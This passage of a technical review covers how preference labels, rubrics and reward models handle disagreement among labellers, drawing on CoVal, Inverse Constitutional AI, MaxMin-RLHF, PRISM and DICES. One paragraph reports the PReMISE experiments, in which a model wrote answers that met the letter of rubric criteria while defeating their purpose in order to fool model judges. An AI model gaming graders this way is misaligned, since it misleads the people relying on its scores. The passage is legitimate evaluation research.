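- the version of the rubric that was in force when each label was made, since guidelines change during a project;
- every verdict on every criterion, along with the weights and the combining rule;
- a pseudonymous identifier for the labeller, which shows whether a dispute involves many people or one unusually strict person;
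- dissenting verdicts, including those that a majority vote overruled;
- rulings on hard cases, with the reasons for them.

Developers can easily lose the rulings. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers gave theirs in a shared chat room, according to a passage Coyne quotes. If nobody keeps such rulings with the dataset, a later reader will have the written instructions but not the ones labellers actually followed.

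Even a small ruling can require discussion that a bare verdict of "no violation" would not record. Glaese and colleagues reproduce one of their own discussions, about a user who had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. Sparrow replied that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, as the user had said. A third noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it had no gender.

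A company can write a detailed rubric and use it for internal audits without publishing it. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower made public in 2021. DeepMind, by contrast, published Sparrow's rules itself. People who can read a rubric can object to its criteria, but they also need to see the labellers' verdicts to check whether the criteria were applied. Seeing both still doesn't give them a say in what the rules are. Glaese and colleagues treat that as a further question, and note that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

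### CoVal, a rubric written by a crowd

OpenAI has tried combining a varied labeller pool with a written rubric. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset, released in January 2026, for which members of the public supplied many of the criteria. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. They saw model-written prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The prompts drew on parts that people could plausibly disagree about in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave.

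The researchers varied the candidate answers by having a model list different views of the ideal answer and then write answers to match. Each participant ranked four of these answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from -10 to 10. A positive rating meant the chatbot should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and ratings further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. These instructions were descriptive, because participants reported what they wanted rather than applying a company policy.

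Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "+1" or a demand that the chatbot "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which OpenAI released in two versions.

The full version keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict, for an average of 15.4 per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary unless asked, but also to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, merged duplicates and selected highly rated, compatible criteria. The core rubric for the Senegal prompt includes neither request about religion.

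Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their core rubric "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among their participants. This happens because a criterion that a small group strongly wants but most participants mildly oppose gets a low average rating and is unlikely to be selected. A developer could recruit a varied pool, collect everyone's reasons, and still lose the minority's when condensing them into a usable rubric. Anyone who grades answers with the core rubric applies a single standard, even though it began as a survey of many views.

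The scoring rule for the full version is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}}\sum_k v_k(x)\,\bar r_k\, n_k^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable score for that prompt. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that many people rated: 16 raters count twice as much as one. Before the division by $S_{\max}$, a criterion that 16 people rate at 4 on average adds 8 points, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 9 adds 9. Averaging can also hide conflict. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it -10, its average is zero, and it affects the score no more than a criterion that everyone was indifferent to. The rule for the core version is simpler: the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets.

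To test the scores, OpenAI recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new sets of answers to 140 of the prompts. Each set contained the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful in general. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed more often with the participants' average ranking, ordering 75% of pairs the same way with the full version and 76% with the core version. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between people, so a score can match the average ranking well but predict one person's choices only modestly.

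On the four answers from the first study, the full version's scores matched the crowd's ranking in only 61% of pairs, and the core version's in 58%, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the answers differed. One possible reason for the gap is that the later test included an answer rewritten to meet the criteria. The core version's good match with the average ranking is weak evidence of how well it reflects minority preferences, because both favour majority preferences in much the same way.

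Readers can use the published examples to audit a judgement themselves. In one, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5-Thinking's reply met all four core criteria, and GPT-5-Chat's met two. One of the criteria GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks this norm is inappropriate could remove it and see whether the ranking holds. The ranking does hold, because GPT-5-Thinking meets all three remaining criteria and GPT-5-Chat meets two. If the reader also removes the request for conversation starters and a short script, the two models tie.

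Readers can question the verdicts too. OpenAI's table marks GPT-5-Chat as affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. But GPT-5-Chat's suggested wording leaves a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's belief. A reader who thinks this fails the criterion would lower GPT-5-Chat's score to one out of four. Readers could not raise this objection if the record showed only which reply people preferred.

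### Recovering criteria from existing labels

Most preference datasets have no rubric, and their labellers are no longer available to explain themselves. Researchers have therefore tried working backwards from the choices. Findeis and colleagues named their method after constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Theirs starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. It has five steps:

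1. A language model reads a preference pair and the labeller's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, recording which answer it favours or that it is irrelevant, and the program compares the results with the labellers' choices.
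5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the ones with the largest surplus of correct predictions over incorrect ones.

The method could recover rules that the researchers had planted, such as preferring cats to dogs. A harder test used human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, with every label reversed. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% when given principles drawn from 65 other pairs. The principles brought no gain on the original labels, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of those labels. The method is therefore hardest to test where labellers and language models share habits, and these may well include some of the habits an auditor would most like to find.

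Findeis and colleagues also searched about 13,000 choices from three datasets for signs of bias. A principle favouring overly long answers predicted 57.7% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 57.1% in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. A preference for numbered lists predicted 73% in AlpacaEval, though it applied to only 12% of the pairs. Favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, whose users tended to choose the opposite. A developer who merged these two datasets would combine labels with opposite tendencies on this point, and could not tell that from the labels alone.

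A more recent method from Amazon also tests whether the recovered criteria predict people's choices. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) have a model list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair, then merge thousands of these into about 20 reusable criteria. They first favoured criteria that often distinguished the two answers, but some of these predicted people's preferences poorly. Length, for example, may separate many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half the time. Keeping only criteria on which the chosen answer usually scored higher raised model judges' accuracy in predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. Inverse Constitutional AI reached 67.5% on the same test.

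Roy and colleagues also tested how easily an answer could satisfy the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. One model tried to write such answers, a second scored them, and a third judged whether the high-scoring ones exploited the wording. At first, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. Tightening the wording, for instance by capping the score of answers with a particular fault, reduced this to 36.0%. These rates are approximate, because a majority of human checkers agreed with only about 73% of the third model's findings of exploitation.

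None of the six methods compared came first on every measure. With the criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI, model judges were slightly more consistent than with Amazon's original ones, but cheating answers also fooled them more often, in 51.7% of attempts. Judges can agree closely with one another and still all make the same mistake because a criterion is badly worded.

### Why a criterion that predicts choices may not explain them

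Suppose labellers choose the answer with more correct information, and such answers tend to be longer. The principle "prefer the longer answer" will then predict many of their choices, even if none of them cares about length. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and cannot show how anybody reasoned. They also stress that several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well.

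The risk of misreading the principles is greatest when they describe groups of people. When Findeis and colleagues applied their method to two groups of PRISM participants from different regions, the principles suggested that one group liked concise answers and that the other often wanted more detail. The result for the first group came from only 30 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that had produced them. They warn that someone could pick whichever explanation suits a prejudice and present it as a fact about a group.

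Asking labellers for their reasons, as CoVal did, provides more direct evidence. But people may justify a choice after making it, and CoVal's participants rated the criteria only after ranking the answers. A better test would change one feature at a time. A researcher could shorten the winning answer without removing any information and ask comparable labellers to choose again. If they still preferred it, length was probably not the reason.

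A reward model learns only from labellers' choices, so if those choices correlate with length, it may learn to reward length even if no labeller cared about it. A criterion recovered from the data is therefore more useful as a warning about what a reward model might learn from it than as an account of what the labellers were thinking.

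## Theory: what a single reward model can learn from people who disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who will read it. If labellers disagree about the answer, that one score has to combine their judgments. The simplest case has two answers and two groups of labellers.

### One gap for two groups

Suppose group A supplies a share $p$ of the labels on a preference pair and chooses answer 1 with probability $a$. Group B supplies the rest and chooses answer 1 with probability $b$. The share of all labels that favour answer 1 is then

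$$q = pa + (1-p)b$$

Training looks for the score gap $g$ between the two answers that makes the average loss smallest:

$$L(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g) - q$. It is zero when the predicted probability equals $q$, so with plenty of labels and a flexible enough model the fitted gap is the log-odds of the pooled choice:

$$g = \log\frac{pa+(1-p)b}{1-pa-(1-p)b}$$

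In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for any number of groups. The fitted probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels.

If two groups have opposite tastes, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the model learns a gap of 1.52 when group A supplies 90% of the labels, 0.32 when it supplies 60%, and 0 when it supplies half. None of these matches the gap it would learn from either group alone, which is 2.20 for group A and −2.20 for group B.

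The model would also learn a gap of zero if every labeller found the two answers equally good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Anyone reading the scores therefore cannot tell whether the labellers disagreed or had no preference.

### What training does with a small gap

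A small gap need not lead to balanced behaviour. Training trades reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the known solution to this problem, which for two answers comes to

$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(2)} = \frac{\pi_0(1)}{\pi_0(2)}\; e^{g/\beta}$$

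where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving each answer and $\pi$ is the trained model's. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and the gap is 0.32. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives answer 1 with probability 0.58, which matches the labels. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is in effect ten times as large, and the probability is 0.96.

Raising group B from 10% to 40% of the labels therefore cuts the gap by almost four fifths but may do little for group B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the chat model goes from giving B's preferred answer about once in four million replies to giving it about once in 26. If group B's share rose to 60%, group A's answer would become the rare one. A more varied pool can change which group's answer the model usually gives, but under a weak penalty the other group's answer is rare either way.

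Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and there is no penalty for departing from the starting model, the model maximises its reward by giving that answer every time. This happens even if the reward model has captured the 51–49 split perfectly, so better labels cannot prevent it. The result also depends on the starting model when there is a penalty. If the starting model gave answer 1 three times as often as answer 2, a reward gap of 0.32 would raise answer 1 to 81% even with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 1.

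Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied output, chosen so that the trained model's probabilities match the reward model's. This reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B.

Matching has its own drawback, which is that fewer people get the answer they would pick. In the 60–40 example, a chat model that always gives answer 1 has a 58% chance of giving a randomly chosen person their preferred answer. A model that gives answer 1 in 58% of replies and answer 2 in the rest has only a 51% chance, because it often gives each group the other's answer. Matching is also a poor aim for questions of fact, where the minority may be wrong.

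### When the prompt gives the group away

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn different preferences for different prompts. If group A labels only English prompts and group B only Tagalog ones, the model can fit both groups' preferences by learning a gap of 2.20 for English and −2.20 for Tagalog. The prompt's language still helps, though less, when it predicts the group imperfectly. For example, if group A supplies 95% of the labels on English prompts, the gap there is 1.82.

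Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much a model can gain from knowing which type of user it is answering. In their example, two equally common types of user prefer opposite answers, and each type values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any chat model that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of one half, whatever mixture of answers it gives, while a model that can see each user's type achieves 1. A model might infer the type from the prompt, the account's settings, custom instructions or stored memory.

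The exception holds only if the clue identifies the labeller during training as well as the user afterwards. For InstructGPT, the language of a prompt was usually a better clue to the customer who wrote it than to the contractor who judged the answers. Many disagreements also don't show in the prompt, since people who disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be may ask for help with a cover letter in the same words.

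### Reweighting and its price

A developer who knows which group each label came from can correct the groups' shares by weighting the labels, without recruiting more labellers. Each label's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the labels. Suppose group A supplied 900 of 1,000 labels on some kind of question but makes up only 60% of the population. Group A's labels each get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and group B's a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The fitted gap falls from 1.52 to 0.32, the same as if the developer had recruited in the right proportions.

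The price is a noisier estimate, because a few labels now carry much of the weight. A standard formula in survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here the 1,000 weighted labels are only as informative as 500 equally weighted ones. If group B had supplied only ten of the 1,000, each of those ten would have a weight of 40, and the whole set would be as informative as about 61 equally weighted labels. It would then be better to collect more labels from group B.

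Reweighting to population shares also gives a small group little influence. If group B is 10% of the population, correct weights leave the gap at 1.52. Shirali and colleagues note that a policymaker might choose to give disadvantaged people more weight than their share of the population, but that is a decision about fairness that can't be made from population figures.

A model can also fit the whole population well but fit groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly. They add that the formula for combining groups works only if nobody belongs to more than one, so a developer cannot just add up separate weights for women, older people and Muslims.

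### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, a single set of scores may be unable to fit the labels exactly. Suppose half of the labellers would score three answers at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. In the pooled choices, the log-odds of the first answer over the second and of the second over the third are both 0.80. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the first over the third should then be 1.60, but they are only 1.05, so the pooled choices don't fit the model even though each labeller's choices do.

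Pooled choices can form a cycle. If three equal groups of labellers rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, two thirds of labellers prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on pairs where labellers split two to one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model's fitted scores rank answers by Borda count when something that affects labellers' choices, such as who they are, is hidden from the model. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a labeller chooses it over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any answer.

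Borda count gives little weight to how strongly people feel. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and 80% of the people who rate it are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose reading about the grant lowers each well-off student's utility by 1 point and raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 points, but four in five labels favour leaving it out.

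If the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned order matches the order of average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover that order from comparisons, however many there are. They argue that neglecting strong feelings is not always bad, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. They also note that under Borda count people can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a labeller who wants one answer to win may do best by always voting against its strongest rival.

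Borda count can also order two answers differently depending on what else labellers were shown, and this is relevant to skew. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of labeller.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the candidates that labellers see, with the rest split evenly between the other two, training favours answer 2. If it makes up 4%, training favours answer 1. The labellers' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help.

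To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 questions, about 20%, some change in how often each option was shown would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 some change would alter the winner. These figures rely on estimated scores and use political groups as a proxy for types of labeller. They suggest that most rankings are stable, but that a developer who recruits a better pool and keeps the old candidate answers may still get a ranking that depends partly on those answers.

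### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as a ratio. The numerator is the average benefit users would get from the best possible chat model, trained by someone who knew exactly how much each user valued each answer. The denominator is the average benefit they get from the model a given method produces. The method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable benefit.

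The analysis covers one prompt at a time. Each user values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number $s$ sets how sharply choices follow values. If $s$ is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 will choose the better one 99.3% of the time. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

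$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

even with an unlimited number of users. The limit is 1.08 when $s$ is 1 and 2.53 when $s$ is 5.

The proof constructs a population in which every pair of answers splits 50–50. When $s$ is 5, 19.9% of users in this population value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel exactly. The special answer has an average value of 0.20 and every other answer 0.08, but a developer who sees only the comparisons has to guess which answer is the special one.

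Gölz and colleagues assume that the comparisons come from a random sample of the users, so better recruitment cannot remove this loss. It arises because a comparison records which option a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

Ordinary RLHF can do worse than the limit. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 when $s$ is 5. If the chat model has to stay close to the starting model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $s$. The bad cases occur when labellers mostly compared answers with a single answer that the chat model can almost never produce. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but ranks the remaining answers in the wrong order.

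An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It searches, without using scores, for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. Brodkey and colleagues tested a version of Nash learning that takes account of known groups, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. They also prove that the limit found by Gölz and colleagues can hold for every group at once, and that the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite. If the smallest group shrinks by half, the developer needs about twice as many users for the same precision.

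### The argument behind MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues ask how well a single reward model can serve one particular group. They compare the chat model trained on everyone's labels with one trained for that group alone, and score both by the group's own preferences. The shortfall is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{D^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the labels, $\epsilon$ measures how far its choices differ from those of other groups, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The remaining symbols are constants that depend on the training problem and on how the model represents answers. The proof assumes that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the group stands out from the rest by more than the others differ among themselves.

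In the example of groups A and B, $\epsilon$ is 0.8. Raising group B from 10% to 40% of the labels lowers $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ from 0.72 to 0.48, so the guaranteed shortfall drops by a third. It reaches zero only when group B supplies every label. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it shows only that one model cannot be the best possible model for two groups that want different things. The result is more useful for showing how the shortfall depends on share, distinctiveness and penalty.

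In an accompanying experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labellers with conflicting instructions about style. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the model predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF, the proposed remedy, trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chat model to raise the reward of the worst-off group. In one test, the chat model's answers beat the original model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% after ordinary training on a ten-to-one mix of majority to minority preferences.

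Shirali and colleagues point out that preference data alone can't identify the worst-off group. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. They prove that preference data determines a ranking only when the groups' scores are combined as a weighted average. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to make an extra assumption about how the groups' scores compare.

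### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Other designs avoid reducing a divided pool to one ordinary score, and each needs something that most preference datasets lack.

| What the reward model keeps | What it needs beyond one anonymous label per pair |
|---|---|
| An average and a spread for each answer | Extra labels on single answers, to fix the scale |
| Several scoring functions that split as the labellers do | The share of labellers who chose each answer |
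| A score for each known group | Each labeller's group, and enough labels from the smallest group |
| A score for each group found by clustering | An identifier for each labeller, and several labels from each |
| One score, with gaps adjusted for disagreement | An estimate of how contested each pair is |

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested them on Anthropic's early dataset, in which labellers judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models were not given the criterion used for each pair. In one version, hidden factors accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on both kinds of label, compared with 11% for helpfulness labels alone and 23% for harmlessness labels alone.

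The spread can also guide decisions. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was also two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. This scoring could hurt minorities, however, because an answer that one group values highly and another mildly dislikes has a wide spread and would rank lower.

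Fang and colleagues show that the spread has no fixed scale if the model learns from pairs alone, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels per answer, recording whether it passes a low bar and a high one. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, and 84% of judgements put an answer above a bar at 0 and 50% put it above a bar at 1, its average is 1 and its spread is about 1. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and from language models, which is cheap but could introduce those models' biases.

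*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions whose rankings split in the same proportions as people's preferences. If 70% of labellers prefer an answer, about 70% of the functions should score it higher. The set can be fairly small because its required size depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of labellers.

When nobody has recorded which group each labeller belongs to, researchers can try to infer the groups while training a reward model for each. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the choices of the labellers assigned to it, and repeat. With 60 simulated labellers of two sharply different kinds, the method sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, but real people are unlikely to divide so neatly.

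Clustering needs several labels from the same person. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, then split them into pairs.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows only which two labels came from the same person can estimate how much people's score gaps vary, and so correct part of the error. If every type of labeller judges every pair, the developer can recover the average score exactly by training only on pairs where all the types agree. But with groups A and B, that would discard 82% of the data. In a test with three artificial types who preferred answers of different lengths, this approach raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

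Training a separate reward model for each group works less well when a group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with smaller minorities and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups did similarly well. A separate reward model learns only from its own group's labels, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of those labels. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a set of shared features from everyone's labels and uses each group's labels only to decide how much each feature counts. This improved win rates by up to 20%. It should work best where groups want broadly the same things in different proportions, and less well where a minority cares about something that hardly appears in the majority's choices.

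**Adjusted gaps.** Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but change the loss to

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

where the margin $m$ is 1 if judgements of the pair are unanimous and 0 if they are evenly split. With ten judgements, a 9–1 split gives 0.8 and a 6–4 split gives 0.2. The margin pushes the model towards wider gaps on pairs that people agree about, so contested pairs end up with relatively narrow ones.

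Padmakumar and colleagues had the language model Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times, because paying people to judge every pair again would have cost too much. They then compared the reward model's predictions with three people's estimates of how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on 106 prompts with more than one good answer, and stayed at 0.80 on 44 prompts with a single correct answer.

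This evidence is encouraging but thin. The test had 150 examples, and it measured agreement with three people's guesses about the public's choices rather than with the choices themselves. Ten samples from one language model may also vary in different ways than ten people would. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves warn that synthetic judgements could misrepresent groups of users.

### What a rubric changes

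In a weighted rubric, labeller $i$ gives criterion $k$ a weight $w_{ik}$. If labellers agree on the verdicts, the gap between two answers for that labeller is

$$g_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\bigl(v_k(1) - v_k(2)\bigr)$$

where $v_k$ is again the verdict on criterion $k$, 1 or 0. All the disagreement is now in the weights. They also record how strongly people feel, which a bare choice leaves out. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging everyone's gaps, so a developer can calculate the average benefit that comparisons alone may fail to reveal. This holds only if the numbers mean the same thing to everyone, so that one person's 5 is comparable with another's.

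Someone still has to combine the weights, and the method can decide the outcome. Suppose an answer includes religious context, which 60% of people rate at −2 and 40% rate at 5. The context should stay if we use the average, which is 0.8, but go if we use the median, which is −2. Averaging takes account of strong feelings but rewards exaggeration, since a person who writes 10 instead of 5 doubles their influence. The median is less sensitive to exaggeration but ignores how strongly the minority feels. Shirali and colleagues describe how to combine preferences as more a social and policy question than a technical one.

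Experiments on Anthropic's dataset illustrate the benefit of recording the criterion behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one ordinary reward model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply on 52% of the trick prompts and the harmlessness model on only 4%, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful reply on 25%, with a trade-off that followed from the mix of labels. With separate models, as with Sparrow's separate rules, a developer can set the trade-off deliberately.

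A rubric does not resolve all disagreement. Averaging the weights does not reconcile labellers who interpret a criterion differently, and the score omits preferences that no criterion covers. A developer might also use each labeller's rubric only to pick the winning answer, then train an ordinary reward model on the winners. This discards the weights, and the reward gap between two answers is again the log-odds of the pooled choice.

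## Surveys and labelling studies: how far labels depend on who gives them

Real groups may differ much less than the imaginary groups with opposite tastes used to illustrate the theory. To measure the differences, researchers have asked different people to judge the same or similar answers and recorded who gave each judgement.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, whom researchers recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid studies. The American and British samples roughly matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. For other countries, the researchers ran 33 separate studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. All participants spoke English, and the pool as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

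Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a chatbot should behave. Most of them (1,396) then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation.

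Because the survey and the ratings share an identifier, researchers can compare what people say they want with what they choose. The two were only weakly related, so a survey of what people want from chatbots is a poor substitute for their judgements of actual answers. In the survey, most participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, where the average was 54.

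The researchers also ranked the 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others', and the order depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, Llama 2 7B fell seven among those from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random draws of 100 participants also gave noisy rankings. The order also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

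Different people also brought up different topics. Older participants talked about elections more than younger ones did, for example, so a gap between two groups' ratings could come from what they asked. The researchers therefore looked at cases where people had asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, a question raised by seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People still preferred different answers.

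A final experiment tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. The researchers drew groups of participants, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white.

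No model was most people's first choice. The most popular one in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Better recruitment might change which model wins, but more than half of participants would still prefer a different one.

### DICES

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so few of them judged the same answer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had every rater judge every item. They recruited 123 Americans to judge 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements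 of each conversation.

Some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the order depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by the share of a group that chose its most popular answer. So a developer who recruits two people from each group cannot assume that they represent it, and the risk that they don't is greater for some groups than others.

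The large number of ratings also lets researchers draw panels of three or five from the 104 raters and see how often the panels reach different verdicts on the same conversation. They could not measure this variation with only three ratings per conversation.

### Different averages and explained disagreement

Studies of this kind often conflate whether groups differ on average with how much of the disagreement between individuals is explained by group membership. Groups can differ clearly on average even when membership explains very little of that disagreement.

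Suppose two groups of equal size rate how harmful an answer is on a scale from 0 to 100. One group's average is 45 and the other's is 55, and within each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. If $d$ is the gap between the averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within each group, membership explains this share of the variance:

$$\frac{d^2/4}{d^2/4 + s^2} = \frac{25}{25 + 625} \approx 0.04$$

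With 1,000 people in each group, the 10-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance. Yet group membership explains only 4% of the variation in ratings. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the stricter group gives the higher rating only 61% of the time.

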